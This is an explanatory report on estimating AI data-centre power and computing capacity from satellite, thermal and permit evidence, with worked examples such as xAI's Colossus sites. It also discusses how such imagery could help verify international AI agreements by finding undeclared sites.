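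The turbines at Southaven could provide a first test of a detector. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) uses public records to list 69 identifiers, 68 of which match delivered turbines. The list shows when each unit arrived, shut down, was disconnected and left, with upper and lower limits on capacity where the dates are uncertain. A researcher could run the detector on an image from any date and compare its count with the number on the list that day. Scoring the detector's individual boxes would also require the position of each turbine. The test would still be narrow, because all images of one yard show the same ground and many of the same machines.

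Some newer detectors find objects from a typed description, without special training, but they have done badly on aerial images. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) tested several, and none scored above 28% on a measure that combines precision and recall. With one prompt wording, Grounding DINO had 93% precision but found only 2.3% of the objects. It also tended to draw a single box around several neighbouring objects, which would undercount units in a row. OWLv2 separated neighbours better but raised 2.2 false alarms for every correct detection.

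Chen tried an older text-prompted detector, OWL-ViT, on three rooftop images and got no bounding boxes. These results are from specialised detectors, so they may not apply to the latest general-purpose models that read both text and images. Those models have improved quickly, but no published test seems to measure how well they count generators in satellite images.

### Clymer's data centre classifier

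In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, released a classifier that predicts whether a site is a data centre. It doesn't count generators or any other objects. Classifying a site is easier than counting its generators because it doesn't require telling individual machines apart.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that the classifier identified every data centre above 10 MW in Clymer's sample. It missed all four sites below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the 10 MW limit is only approximate, and the classifier might start to fail anywhere in that range.

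Four misses are also too few to show that small sites are undetectable, since a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The perfect record on large sites is equally hard to interpret without knowing how many there were. If there were 20, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the classifier finds at least 86% of such sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the sample size, the source of the images or the number of false alarms. The classifier's precision is unknown without the number of false alarms, since software that labelled every large industrial building a data centre would also find all the large data centres.

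The two authors acknowledge that their limit for satellite detection, about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips or 10 MW, rests on this single analysis. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) also says satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 MW, but cites another source for this and does not test it.

### Why accuracy drops in new places

A detector learns whatever separates the labelled objects from everything else in its training images, and some of those differences are local. Duke University's *Unlocking Earth Observation Datasets with GEODOME* (2021) says that models trained in one region often do not work well in others. TowerScout had a mild form of this problem, with precision falling from 90% to 81% in Boston and recall from 95% to 87% in Athens, although New York, Philadelphia, Boston and Athens are all in the eastern United States. The Athens test had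 only 61 towers, so the plausible range for recall there is 76 to 94%. The New York and Philadelphia scores may be slightly too high, since some test tiles may overlap training tiles at their edges.

One reason detectors miss units is that the equipment differs from what they were trained on. TowerScout cannot find cooling towers with fans on the side, and Wong and colleagues expect it to miss rare or new designs. A turbine detector trained on the round stacks of Titan 130s could also miss the rectangular stacks of TM2500s.

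The sun's angle changes how the same machine looks. Shadows across a fan made some towers hard for TowerScout to recognise. Shadows can also hide the gaps between machines. If containers 3 m high stand 3 m apart and the sun shines across the gaps from 60° above the horizon, each container casts a 1.7 m shadow, leaving a strip of bright gravel in every gap. At 20° the shadow would be 8.2 m long on open ground, so the gaps are completely dark. A detector trained only on summer images might not separate the containers in winter.

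Satellite images also differ in resolution, colour and viewing angle. A detector trained on images taken from straight above may have had no examples of the side of a generator, which can appear in images taken at an angle.

False alarms come from background objects that resemble the target, so they vary with the setting. In cities, TowerScout mistook water towers and patio umbrellas for cooling towers. Around a new data centre, the likely false alarms are construction cabins, battery containers and parked lorries. Training images of finished power plants would give a detector few examples from which to learn to reject them.

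The most direct remedy is to add labelled images from the new region. Wong and colleagues sped up the labelling by running an early version of their detector on images of Seattle, Las Vegas, Baton Rouge and Irvine, then correcting its boxes by hand. For generators, developers could label ordinary power plants and rental yards in each region, which would give them more examples than data centres alone.

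### Synthetic training images

Developers can also make artificial images. Wong and colleagues cut out pictures of cooling towers and pasted one to three into each of 119 scenes from Atlanta, Chicago and Houston, then blurred the edges so the towers blended in. Duke University's *Energy infrastructure mapping using AI* describes a project that used image-generating models and changes of visual style to create overhead pictures of energy equipment.

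It is hard to tell how much the pasted towers helped. TowerScout's recall in New York and Philadelphia rose from 91% to 95% with almost no loss of precision, but the team had also added the second-stage classifier and real images from more cities. The artificial images made up only about 6% of the training set.

Artificial images could be especially useful for tight rows of units, because developers can choose the spacing and know the exact count. They would need to paste whole rows, with gaps from half a metre upward and shadows that all point the same way. Otherwise, a detector might learn to recognise the pasted edges. The final test should still use real images of sites not in the training set.

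### Human review

Reviewing a detector's boxes is much faster than searching an image from scratch. TowerScout searched the 45 blocks in Manhattan in 7.6 seconds, while the epidemiologists took an average of 84 minutes, more than 600 times as long. The speedup is smaller in real investigations. According to CDC's *AI's Role in Stopping Legionnaires' Disease*, the tool cuts the time from four hours to five minutes, a factor of 48. People still have to check the results, which probably explains much of the difference.

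Checking only the detector's boxes can make the count less accurate. In Athens, the unchecked total was 2% too high. A perfect reviewer would delete the nine false alarms and leave 53 towers, 13% below the true number. In Boston, the error would change from 13% too high to 8% too low. Utah's mapping agency, UGRC (2023), ran TowerScout across the state and manually reviewed detections with a confidence above 0.5. That removes false alarms but cannot recover towers the detector missed or scored at 0.5 or below.

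Developers often set detectors to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer objects. *Mapping industrial poultry operations at scale with deep learning and aerial imagery* (2021) gives recall more weight than precision in its scoring, because later processing can remove false alarms but cannot find missed barns.

At a known power plant, it is better to have a person search the whole yard, since it is small. The reviewer can add machines the model missed, split boxes that cover two machines, and delete duplicates. A second person should count the machines without seeing the first count, since the four epidemiologists' totals differed by up to 39%.

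### Adding thermal images

Software can align an optical image with a thermal image and check for a hot spot inside the box marking each generator counted in the optical one. At Vineland in June, this would have divided the 62 generators into 25 running and 37 apparently idle.

Thermal images can also correct the optical count. Two separate hot stacks inside one box suggest that the detector has merged two generators, and a hot spot outside every box may be a generator it missed. But this works only for generators that are running. If the detector missed six of the 62 generators at random, and 25 of the 62 were hot, the thermal image would show two or three of the missing six on average.

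The thermal and optical images have to be aligned to within about half the distance between machines, which is 3 m for containers 6 m apart. A drone carrying both cameras can probably achieve this, but HotSat-2's location error of up to 15 m could shift every hot spot two containers along the row. The number of hot spots would stay the same, but the software would assign them to the wrong generators. This matters most where a yard contains different models, because the running capacity depends on which machines are hot.

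## How is a count turned into megawatts?

An analyst can estimate a site's capacity by multiplying the number of generators by the power each can produce. Counting the cooling units gives a second estimate, because they must remove nearly all the heat from the computers. The two methods go wrong in different ways, so comparing them can expose mistakes in either.

### Correcting the count

False alarms raise a detector's count and missed machines lower it. If tests on similar images have established the detector's precision and recall, an analyst can correct for both:

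true units ≈ detections × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 draws 40 boxes. About 36 of the boxes contain real generators. Those 36 are about 80% of the generators present, so the site has about 45. At 16 MW each, roughly the output of a Titan 130, the 45 generators total about 720 MW.

The correction is right only on average. Even if both scores are exact, chance alone gives a 95% range of about 37 to 53 units, or 590 to 850 MW. The scores may also differ at a new site. The same boxes would imply 51 units at a recall of 0.7 and 40 at 0.9. The detector may also miss several neighbouring units at once in a tight row, which makes the true range wider.

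The correction therefore works best for totals across many sites, where chance errors partly cancel.

### Which machine is it?

Misidentifying the type of turbine can change the estimate far more than miscounting. If an analyst mistook all 45 turbines for TM2500s of about 35 MW each, the estimate would rise from 720 to 1,575 MW. Leaving the count uncorrected at 40 would lower it by only 80 MW, while mistaking five of the 45 turbines for TM2500s would raise it by 95 MW.

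| Assumption | Units | MW each | Total in MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected count | 40 | 16 | 640 |
| Corrected count | 45 | 16 | 720 |
| Corrected count with 95% range | 37–53 | 16 | 590–850 |
| Wrong machine | 45 | 35 | 1,575 |
| Wrong machine with 95% range | 37–53 | 35 | 1,300–1,860 |

The two ranges don't overlap, so an analyst who is unsure of the type should report both. With 80% confidence in the smaller machine, the weighted average is 891 MW, which falls outside both ranges.

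Most large plants mix several generator models. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* lists the 41 permanent generators that Mississippi has permitted at Southaven: 17 of 16.5 MW, 16 of 35 MW and eight of 50 MW. Their combined capacity is about 1,240 MW. Assuming that all 41 were the same model would give an estimate between 677 MW, for the smallest, and 2,050 MW, for the largest.

An average from an earlier date can also give the wrong total. Southaven had 27 temporary turbines in late 2025, with a combined capacity of 495 MW, or about 18 MW each. The 19 that xAI added between March and May 2026 averaged about 26 MW. An analyst who applied the old average to all 46 would get about 840 MW, but the two batches total about 995 MW.

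Old counts can be an even bigger problem. According to Cleanview, the groups that sued xAI in April 2026 believed the site had 33 turbines, and the state regulator later put the number at 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May, with a total capacity of about 1.3 GW. At that fleet's average of 22 MW per turbine, the difference between 33 and 59 turbines is about 570 MW.

### Hot days, spare machines and the grid

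Nameplate capacity overstates what a plant can deliver at any one time. A rough allowance for spare machines and hot weather is:

available power = (units − spares) × nameplate capacity × hot-day factor

Turbines lose output in hot weather partly because warm air is thinner, so less of it passes through the machine. The TM2500 produces 32 MW on a 30 °C day, about 7% below its usual 34.5 MW. If the plant in the example loses 10% of its output to heat and keeps five of its 45 turbines in reserve, it can deliver 40 × 16 MW × 0.9, or 576 MW. The 10% loss and the five spares are illustrative. An analyst usually has to guess the number of spares, because a spare turbine looks the same as the others.

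Batteries should stay out of the total because they generate no power. Their power ratings are also uncertain. Cleanview lists 119 Tesla battery units at Colossus 1 with about 120 MW, but its timeline for the same site lists 168 units with 324 MW, nearly twice as much per unit.

Estimating a site's power from its turbine count can give a figure that is far too low if the site also draws power from the grid. The 12 turbines at Colossus 1 can generate about 198 MW, but Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts the site's IT power at 340 MW. The difference comes from the grid, which Cleanview believes can supply 300 MW there.

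Colossus 2 had no utility power when Cleanview described it in 2026, so its turbines limited how much power it could use. That may soon change, as Musk said on 29 November that a new connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority would add almost 1 GW. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reports that the utility has given no capacity or date, and that its last documented approval was for an unspecified amount above 100 MW.

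### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI's main method avoids the generators altogether. Its researchers identify the cooling units in an image and use two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak power usage effectiveness

Epoch AI estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor area. It derived the relationships between these features and capacity from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove.

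Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. Peak PUE compares the two capacities, while ordinary PUE compares energy use over a period such as a year. Unless it has better information, Epoch AI uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for large cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. A site with 100 MW of IT power would need 120 or 140 MW in total.

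Peak PUE is normally higher than the annual average because cooling takes the most power on hot days. Google's annual average PUE was 1.09 in 2025. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, by the chip and data-centre research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that cooling takes 60 to 80% of the electricity that doesn't go to computing.

SemiAnalysis also warns that PUE figures aren't always comparable. Fans inside the servers usually count as IT load, so replacing them with liquid cooling can raise a site's PUE even as its total consumption falls.

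### Seven cooling towers in Omaha

One building at Google's data centre in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 m wide. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 15 MW per fan. A permit document provides a check, because it lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

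144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but this confirms only the cooling capacity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 79 MW of IT power for each finished building. With an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1, the first formula would give about 191 MW, or 2.4 times as much.

Google may have installed spare towers, sized them for the hottest and most humid days, or left room for chips that use more power. Any of these would make the cooling equipment look too big for the computers inside, so a cooling count is closer to an upper limit on IT power than a direct measurement, much as a turbine count is at a site with no grid supply.

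### How large are the errors?

Epoch AI's estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it has obtained the true cooling capacity. In other cases, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips. Epoch AI tuned the model partly on the same reference data, so errors at new sites could be larger.

A further analysis suggests that 80% of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 500 MW, that means a range of about 360 to 700 MW. Going by the product specifications, errors could be as large as a factor of two, depending on how the operator runs the equipment.

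Weather is one reason for that spread. A dry cooler's capacity depends on how much warmer its water is than the outside air. With water at 45 °C, it can remove roughly three times as much heat when the air is at 15 °C as when it is at 35 °C.

SemiAnalysis' *From Tokens to Burgers* reports that Colossus 2 uses both dry coolers and adiabatic coolers, which spray a fine mist to cool the incoming air. This complicates the conversion to megawatts, because an adiabatic cooler's capacity on a hot day depends on whether the mist is on.

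Fan speed also matters, and the Federation of American Scientists points out that an optical image cannot show it. The Federation recommends treating the results as approximate capacities, not as measurements of energy use. For Colossus 1, it gives Epoch AI's range as 200 to 500 MW and calls this consistent with the published 300 MW, but a range this wide would also fit a 450 MW site.

The factor of 1.4 does not allow for misidentified equipment. Epoch AI, for example, got 1.5 GW for one building at Microsoft's Fairwater site when it mistook condensers for cooling towers. Cooling towers remove much more heat per fan because some of their water evaporates. Air that passes through a 5.5 m fan at 10 m per second and warms by 15 °C carries away about 4 MW, compared with 15 MW for each cooling tower fan in Omaha. Such a mistake could therefore inflate an estimate three- or fourfold. The Fairwater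 error might have gone unnoticed on a larger building.

Using several sources makes such mistakes easier to catch. For Stargate Abilene, Epoch AI compared six values for each building's facility power, some from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The values ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy.

Extra sources help more if they are independent. If two independent estimates each have an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, their average has an 80% chance of being within a factor of about 1.27. Two news reports that rely on the same company statement don't improve the estimate in this way.

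The Abilene figures also show that the turbines alone can be misleading. At 147 MW per building, the site's 360.5 MW gas plant could power two buildings and part of a third.

### Was Colossus 2 a gigawatt site in January 2026?

On 17 January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI disagreed two days later in a post reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026). Epoch AI said the site was running but lacked the cooling to operate 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. The article puts the cooling capacity at about 350 MW.

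The number of chips allows a separate calculation of the power needed:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment other than the AI servers. Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often, because companies rarely disclose how many chips they have. However, SpaceX, which merged with xAI in February 2026, later described the first cluster in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing lists about 110,000 chips and 210 MW of "compute power", which Epoch AI takes to mean server power. The cluster's IT power would then be 210 × 1.14, or 239 MW.

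That is about 2.2 kW per chip, so 550,000 similar chips would need about 1.2 GW. Cooling of 350 MW could support fewer than a third of them.

The turbine count supports the same conclusion. Southaven had 27 turbines in January, with a nameplate capacity of about 495 MW, and Colossus 2 had no utility power, so the site could not have drawn a gigawatt continuously even with every turbine at full output. This evidence is stronger than the cooling estimate alone because it does not depend on fan sizes or the weather.

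Musk and xAI do not appear to have answered Epoch AI's post directly. *SpaceX Has Two AI Compute Stories; Only One Generates Revenue* quotes the filing's figure of about 1.0 GW of compute power for the two Colossus sites combined, which supports Epoch AI.

Epoch AI has since revised its timeline, mainly by combining the filing with dated images:

| Date | Main evidence | Estimated IT power |
|---|---|---|
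| September 2025 | 121 chillers, about 200 MW of cooling | none given |
| October 2025 | first cluster, 210 MW of server power | 239 MW |
| January 2026 | more cooling under construction | 239 MW |
| April 2026 | second cluster, 220 MW of server power | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | expansion of more than 400 MW of server power | 946 MW |

The September count has some outside support, because SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* counted 119 chillers in August and also estimated about 200 MW of cooling. The revised January figure is well below 350 MW, presumably because xAI installed cooling equipment before the computers it would cool.

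For June, the filing implies 830 MW of server power, or 946 MW of IT power. But the filing described the last 400 MW as the next phase of expansion, so Epoch AI needed evidence that xAI had completed it. The cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. Both estimates are slightly below 946 MW, but the differences are well within the likely errors. The images were more useful here for dating the expansion than for measuring it.

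Epoch AI's forecasts were also too early at first. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put the date when Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of facility power at February 2026. The January post moved the date to May, which fits the revised timeline. The April figure corresponds to 686 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.4, and the mid-June figure to more than 1.1 GW even at a PUE of 1.2.

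### From installed capacity to AI computing

Announcements often refer to a site's planned size. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* separates this from operational capacity, the power that a site can already draw. Epoch AI says that average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity because of maintenance and idle time.

The table shows each step for the earlier example of 45 turbines. The assumptions are that the site has no grid supply, its peak PUE is 1.4, and the owner has installed as many computers as the plant can support on a hot day.

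| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nameplate capacity | 45 × 16 MW | 720 MW |
| Available on a hot day | 40 × 16 MW × 0.9 | 576 MW |
| Maximum IT power | 576 MW ÷ 1.4 | 411 MW |
| Average IT power | 60–80% of 411 MW | 247–329 MW |

Average IT power is therefore about a third to a half of nameplate capacity, before allowing for errors in the count. A site still filling its halls would use even less.

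Megawatts are also an unreliable guide to computing capacity, because newer chips do more work with the same power. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same maximum speed. It estimates that each Omaha building has 79 MW of IT power, but that the one opened in April 2024 holds 40,000 H100-equivalents and the one opened in June 2026 holds about 111,000. An analyst could not have seen this difference in images of three similar buildings with similar cooling towers.

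Computing capacity per megawatt also varies between different companies' chips. By Epoch AI's figures, Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, has 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene has 824 MW and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, which is about a fifth less power but a quarter more computing capacity.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing has doubled every seven. Over 20 months, those rates would multiply power by four and computing by about seven. Anyone converting megawatts into computing therefore needs to know when the owner installed the chips, and preferably which chips they are.

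H100-equivalents measure capacity. They give the chips' theoretical maximum speed and don't show how much of the time the chips are busy.

### Backup generators

The backup diesel generators listed in air-quality permits offer another rough check. Epoch AI says owners often install enough of them to cover the site's peak power. Other sites have much less backup capacity than peak power, and this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centres.

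Suppose a site has 100 diesel generators of 2.5 MW each, or 250 MW in total. If a fifth of them are spares and the rest cover the whole site, its peak facility power is 200 MW. If average use is 60 to 80% of the peak, the site uses 120 to 160 MW on average, and the generators' total capacity overstates its consumption by at least half. But if the 200 MW covers only half the site, the peak is 400 MW and average use is 240 to 320 MW, so the generators' total capacity could understate consumption.

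An owner might accept partial backup because a training run can save its progress and resume after a power cut. Cooling pumps, networks and computers that serve customers are harder to switch off, so the diesel generators may cover only those. An optical image cannot show which equipment the generators supply.

Permits list the generators a company planned to install, so they can be out of date. To leave out machines that were never installed, an analyst can count the diesel generators in a recent image and take the capacity of each from the permit. This gives a better figure for backup capacity, but the analyst still needs a cooling estimate or a utility record to tell whether the backup covers the whole load.

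## Can imagery find a site nobody has declared?

In all the earlier examples, analysts knew where to look from permits, lawsuits, news reports and company announcements, and the images then helped them count the machines. A government looking for secret data centres would have to search a whole country.

Public searches miss many sites even when nobody is hiding them. Epoch AI's map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide by November 2025, according to 404 Media. This share is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI set out to cover only the largest sites. Epoch AI also expects to miss sites too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and many below 100 MW.

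Searching for an unknown site also costs far more than checking a known one. The Federation of American Scientists puts commercial satellite images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At the lowest price, a 10 km² image of a known site would cost $150, while imaging the whole United States once would cost nearly $150 million.

### Proposals for verifying AI agreements

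Some researchers want governments to agree on a treaty limiting the most powerful AI systems. Such a treaty would need ways to detect cheating. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance. The researchers behind the proposals disagree about how much a treaty could rely on it.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, are the most hopeful about finding undeclared sites. They list satellite and aerial imaging among the methods a country can use without another's permission, and call infrared particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. A data centre must release its heat, but most of it leaves in moving air, which thermal satellites barely detect. Wasil and colleagues also acknowledge that a country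 could disguise a data centre as another energy-intensive site, such as a power plant, or divide the computers among smaller sites.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate visual and infrared satellites as highly feasible within a year. Even so, they would base a treaty on tracking AI chips from the factory onwards rather than on searching for secret data centres, because fewer than 20 plants make the chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres. They think searching for buildings might be effective if the treaty covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips.

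*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main layers of checks, including whistleblower programmes and monitoring devices attached to chips. It lists satellite and aerial images, including infrared, among 15 supplementary methods that are too limited or too easy to evade to be used alone. Inspectors would visit suspect sites found in the images. Images could also make cheating riskier, because hiding a site from satellites may require more contractors, any of whom could report it.

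Nuclear inspection is the closest precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite images to check what countries tell it and to plan its visits, as Wasil and colleagues note. But the images are still hard to interpret after decades of experience. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an experiment that combined thermal and optical images to look for signs of nuclear weapons work, and says no existing method can automatically tell whether a site is making weapons.

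### Does a steady temperature identify a data centre?

Scher and Thiergart suggest that a data centre may be recognisable in thermal imagery because it stays within a narrow range of temperatures, as its chips run and need cooling all day. They cite no measurements of this, and simple heat-flow estimates count against it.

A satellite records the temperature of the roof, which varies even though the air inside the halls may well stay at a steady temperature. If a hall is at 25 °C on a 5 °C night, and each square metre of insulated roof lets through 0.2 watts for every degree of difference, 4 watts per square metre reach the outer surface. If that surface loses 10 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, as in the earlier ground-warming estimate, the roof becomes 0.4 °C warmer. By day, a pale roof that absorbs 30% of strong sunlight takes in about 240 watts per square metre and could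 warm by 24 °C. The roof's temperature therefore changes through the day much as an empty warehouse's would.

The cooling equipment's temperature is no steadier. A fan deck that is always 10 °C warmer than the outside air would warm from 20 to 35 °C as the air warmed from 10 °C at night to 25 °C in the afternoon. Lakes and reservoirs have much steadier surface temperatures than buildings, so a search for narrow temperature ranges would mostly find water.

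Satellites also record a daily cycle poorly. ECOSTRESS needs about 60 days to pass over a site at every hour of the day, and at one image every four days it would collect about 15 images in that time, all in different weather. Weather satellites in geostationary orbit can take an image every few minutes, but their thermal pixels are about 2 km wide, and the fan deck for a 100 MW load would warm one by only about 0.01 °C.

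How steadily a gas plant runs is a more useful clue to its purpose. A peaking plant runs only when demand on the public grid is high, while turbines that power a data centre run day and night. If a peaking plant ran 10% of the time, an analyst who checked it at four random moments would have a one in 10,000 chance of finding it running every time. The analyst would need to spread the checks over several seasons, because peaking plants may run every day during a heatwave.

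### Heim and Pilz's objection

In late 2024 AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they argued this because images show little about how many chips a site has, what type they are or how much electricity they use.

The Federation agrees that images cannot show chips, but replies that they can still verify construction and support rough estimates of capacity. One of its two case studies is a planned 100 MW data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. On 21 April 2025 the developer, Khazna, reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

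This is a good answer for known sites. Heim and Pilz's point about power is also weaker now, because Epoch AI estimates that most of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Their point about chips still holds. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Omaha site has the computing capacity of 199,000 H100 chips, but it bases that figure on regulatory filings and chip availability as well as images. An undeclared site would have no such filings.

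The Ajman images also show how little evidence a searcher would have. In May 2024, five months before Khazna announced the project, the site consisted of two fenced construction yards and some temporary storage units. The Federation could identify these as the start of a data centre because it knew what Khazna later built there.

The two sides largely agree about searching for hidden sites. The Federation says optical images are not well suited to finding data centres from scratch, and it calls automated detection mainly conceptual. "Mainly conceptual" is a little too strong, since Clymer's classifier already exists. Heim also co-wrote Baker and colleagues' report, in which satellite images have a supporting role.

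### Nineteen real sites and a thousand false alarms

Because undeclared sites are rare, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag the wrong places. Suppose a country has a million candidate places, and 20 of them are undeclared AI sites. The detector finds 95% of the real sites and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other places:

true finds = 20 × 0.95 = 19

false alarms = 999,980 × 0.001 = about 1,000

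precision = 19 ÷ 1,019 = 1.9%

Better recall would hardly help, because a detector that found every real site would add only one to the list. The false-alarm rate matters far more:

| False-alarm rate | True finds | False alarms | Share of flagged places that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 0.0019% (1 in 53,000) | 19 | 19 | 50% |

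No one appears to have published a false-alarm rate for a national search, and precision measured in one place cannot be used instead. TowerScout's precision was 81 to 90% in cities with many cooling towers, but it would be much lower where towers were rare.

Inspectors could not visit all 1,019 flagged places. The New START nuclear treaty, now expired, allowed 18 inspections a year, according to Wasil and colleagues. At that rate, the visits would take about 57 years.

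Declarations would shorten the list of sites analysts need to investigate. In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, which they thought was probably an undercount. Even a perfect data-centre detector would flag all of them, but analysts could cross off any that countries had declared. However, Scher and Thiergart warn that governments may be reluctant to declare data centres that run classified networks.

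### Lookalikes

Many of the false alarms would come from sites that have the same equipment as a self-powered AI data centre:

| Site | Features in common | Possible differences |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency mine | halls of computers, large cooling equipment, sometimes its own generators | simpler buildings or rows of containers |
| Pipeline compressor station | gas turbines, stacks, air filters, coolers | pipelines on both sides, no data halls |
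| Peaking power plant | the same turbine models in neat rows | runs for few hours, power lines lead away, no data halls |
| Oil and gas works | turbines, hot stacks, long banks of fans | flares, tanks and processing columns |
| Factory with its own power plant | large halls, steady load | deliveries of raw materials, storage yards |
| Hospital or cold store | chillers and backup generators | much smaller equipment, car parks or loading bays |

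Cryptocurrency mines are the hardest to rule out because they also contain large numbers of computers, and some mining companies have converted their halls to AI. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 mines with a total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Payload reported that the Rockdale image SatVu used to promote data-centre monitoring shows a mine.

Heat alone does not distinguish AI compute sites from other industrial sites. SatVu also promotes its thermal images for monitoring steel and cement works, oil and gas operations and power generation, according to DataCentreNews UK. A combination of features is better evidence. Turbines next to large windowless halls with banks of chillers, and no power lines leading away, would rule out most compressor stations and peaking plants, but not a self-powered cryptocurrency mine.

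### From cheap images to costly ones

Analysts can reduce false alarms by searching in stages, starting with cheap images. Scientific American's *War is getting harder to hide from space* compares two commercial fleets that suit different stages. Planet's hundreds of satellites cover the whole globe. Vantor's ten satellites cannot match that coverage, but they can resolve objects the size of a cutting board and return to a priority spot 15 times a day.

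A search could begin with Sentinel-2's free images, which show cleared land and large new roofs, and with VIIRS data on hot spots. Analysts would remove the declared sites, order detailed optical images of the remaining candidates, and order thermal images only of those that still looked suspicious. The table continues the earlier example with illustrative accuracy figures:

| Stage | Real sites that pass | Other places that pass | Real sites left | Other places left |
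|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | – | – | 20 | 999,980 |
| Free wide-area images | 95% | 0.1% | 19 | 1,000 |
| Detailed optical images | 90% | 5% | 17 | 50 |
| Night thermal images | 80% | 20% | 14 | 10 |

The final list has 24 places, few enough to inspect in about 16 months at the rate of inspections under New START. At $1,000 per image, the detailed optical stage would cost about $1 million, compared with nearly $150 million to photograph the whole United States at the lowest price. But the search misses six of the 20 real sites.

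The calculation also assumes that errors at each stage are independent. A cryptocurrency mine could pass all three stages, so a real search would probably produce more false candidates than the table shows.

Construction is the best time to look, because change is easier to spot than a finished building. Sentinel-2 passes over a site about 73 times during a year of construction, so some images should be clear even in a cloudy region. Comparing images from different dates also rules out most older buildings. This works less well when a developer moves into an existing building, as xAI did with a disused factory for Colossus 1.

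### How small a site can a search find?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres down to about 10 MW if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that. Their explanation is that smaller sites use more ordinary cooling equipment:

| Computing capacity | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | cooling towers or large chiller plants | very large buildings |
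| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | small outdoor units | many ordinary commercial buildings |

At 10 MW, the main clue is an unusual amount of cooling for the size of the building. The computers fit in about 2,000 m². Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those larger than 18,500 m² have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. At 0.1 MW, the whole data centre fits in a 12 m container.

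The clue is weaker for AI sites that use air-cooled chillers instead of towers. A chiller rated at 300 tons of refrigeration removes about 1.1 MW of heat, so a 10 MW site would need nine or ten. That is a lot for a small building, but each unit looks like one on a hospital roof. The 10 MW limit is also approximate, since it comes from Clymer's small test.

Larger sites might also go undetected if someone deliberately hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody could rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

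Chip records give a rough upper limit on how much computing could be hidden. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips produced, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for. At 1 kW each, a million chips would use about 1 GW. That is ten times the level, about 100 MW, at which Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment becomes difficult.

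A country could also split a training run among smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 chips divided among 20 data centres, each with 5,000 chips and a demand of about 6 MW, which is below the 10 MW limit. But if a search had an independent 5% chance of finding each site, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). Analysts would still have to recognise the site among the many ordinary buildings with similar equipment.

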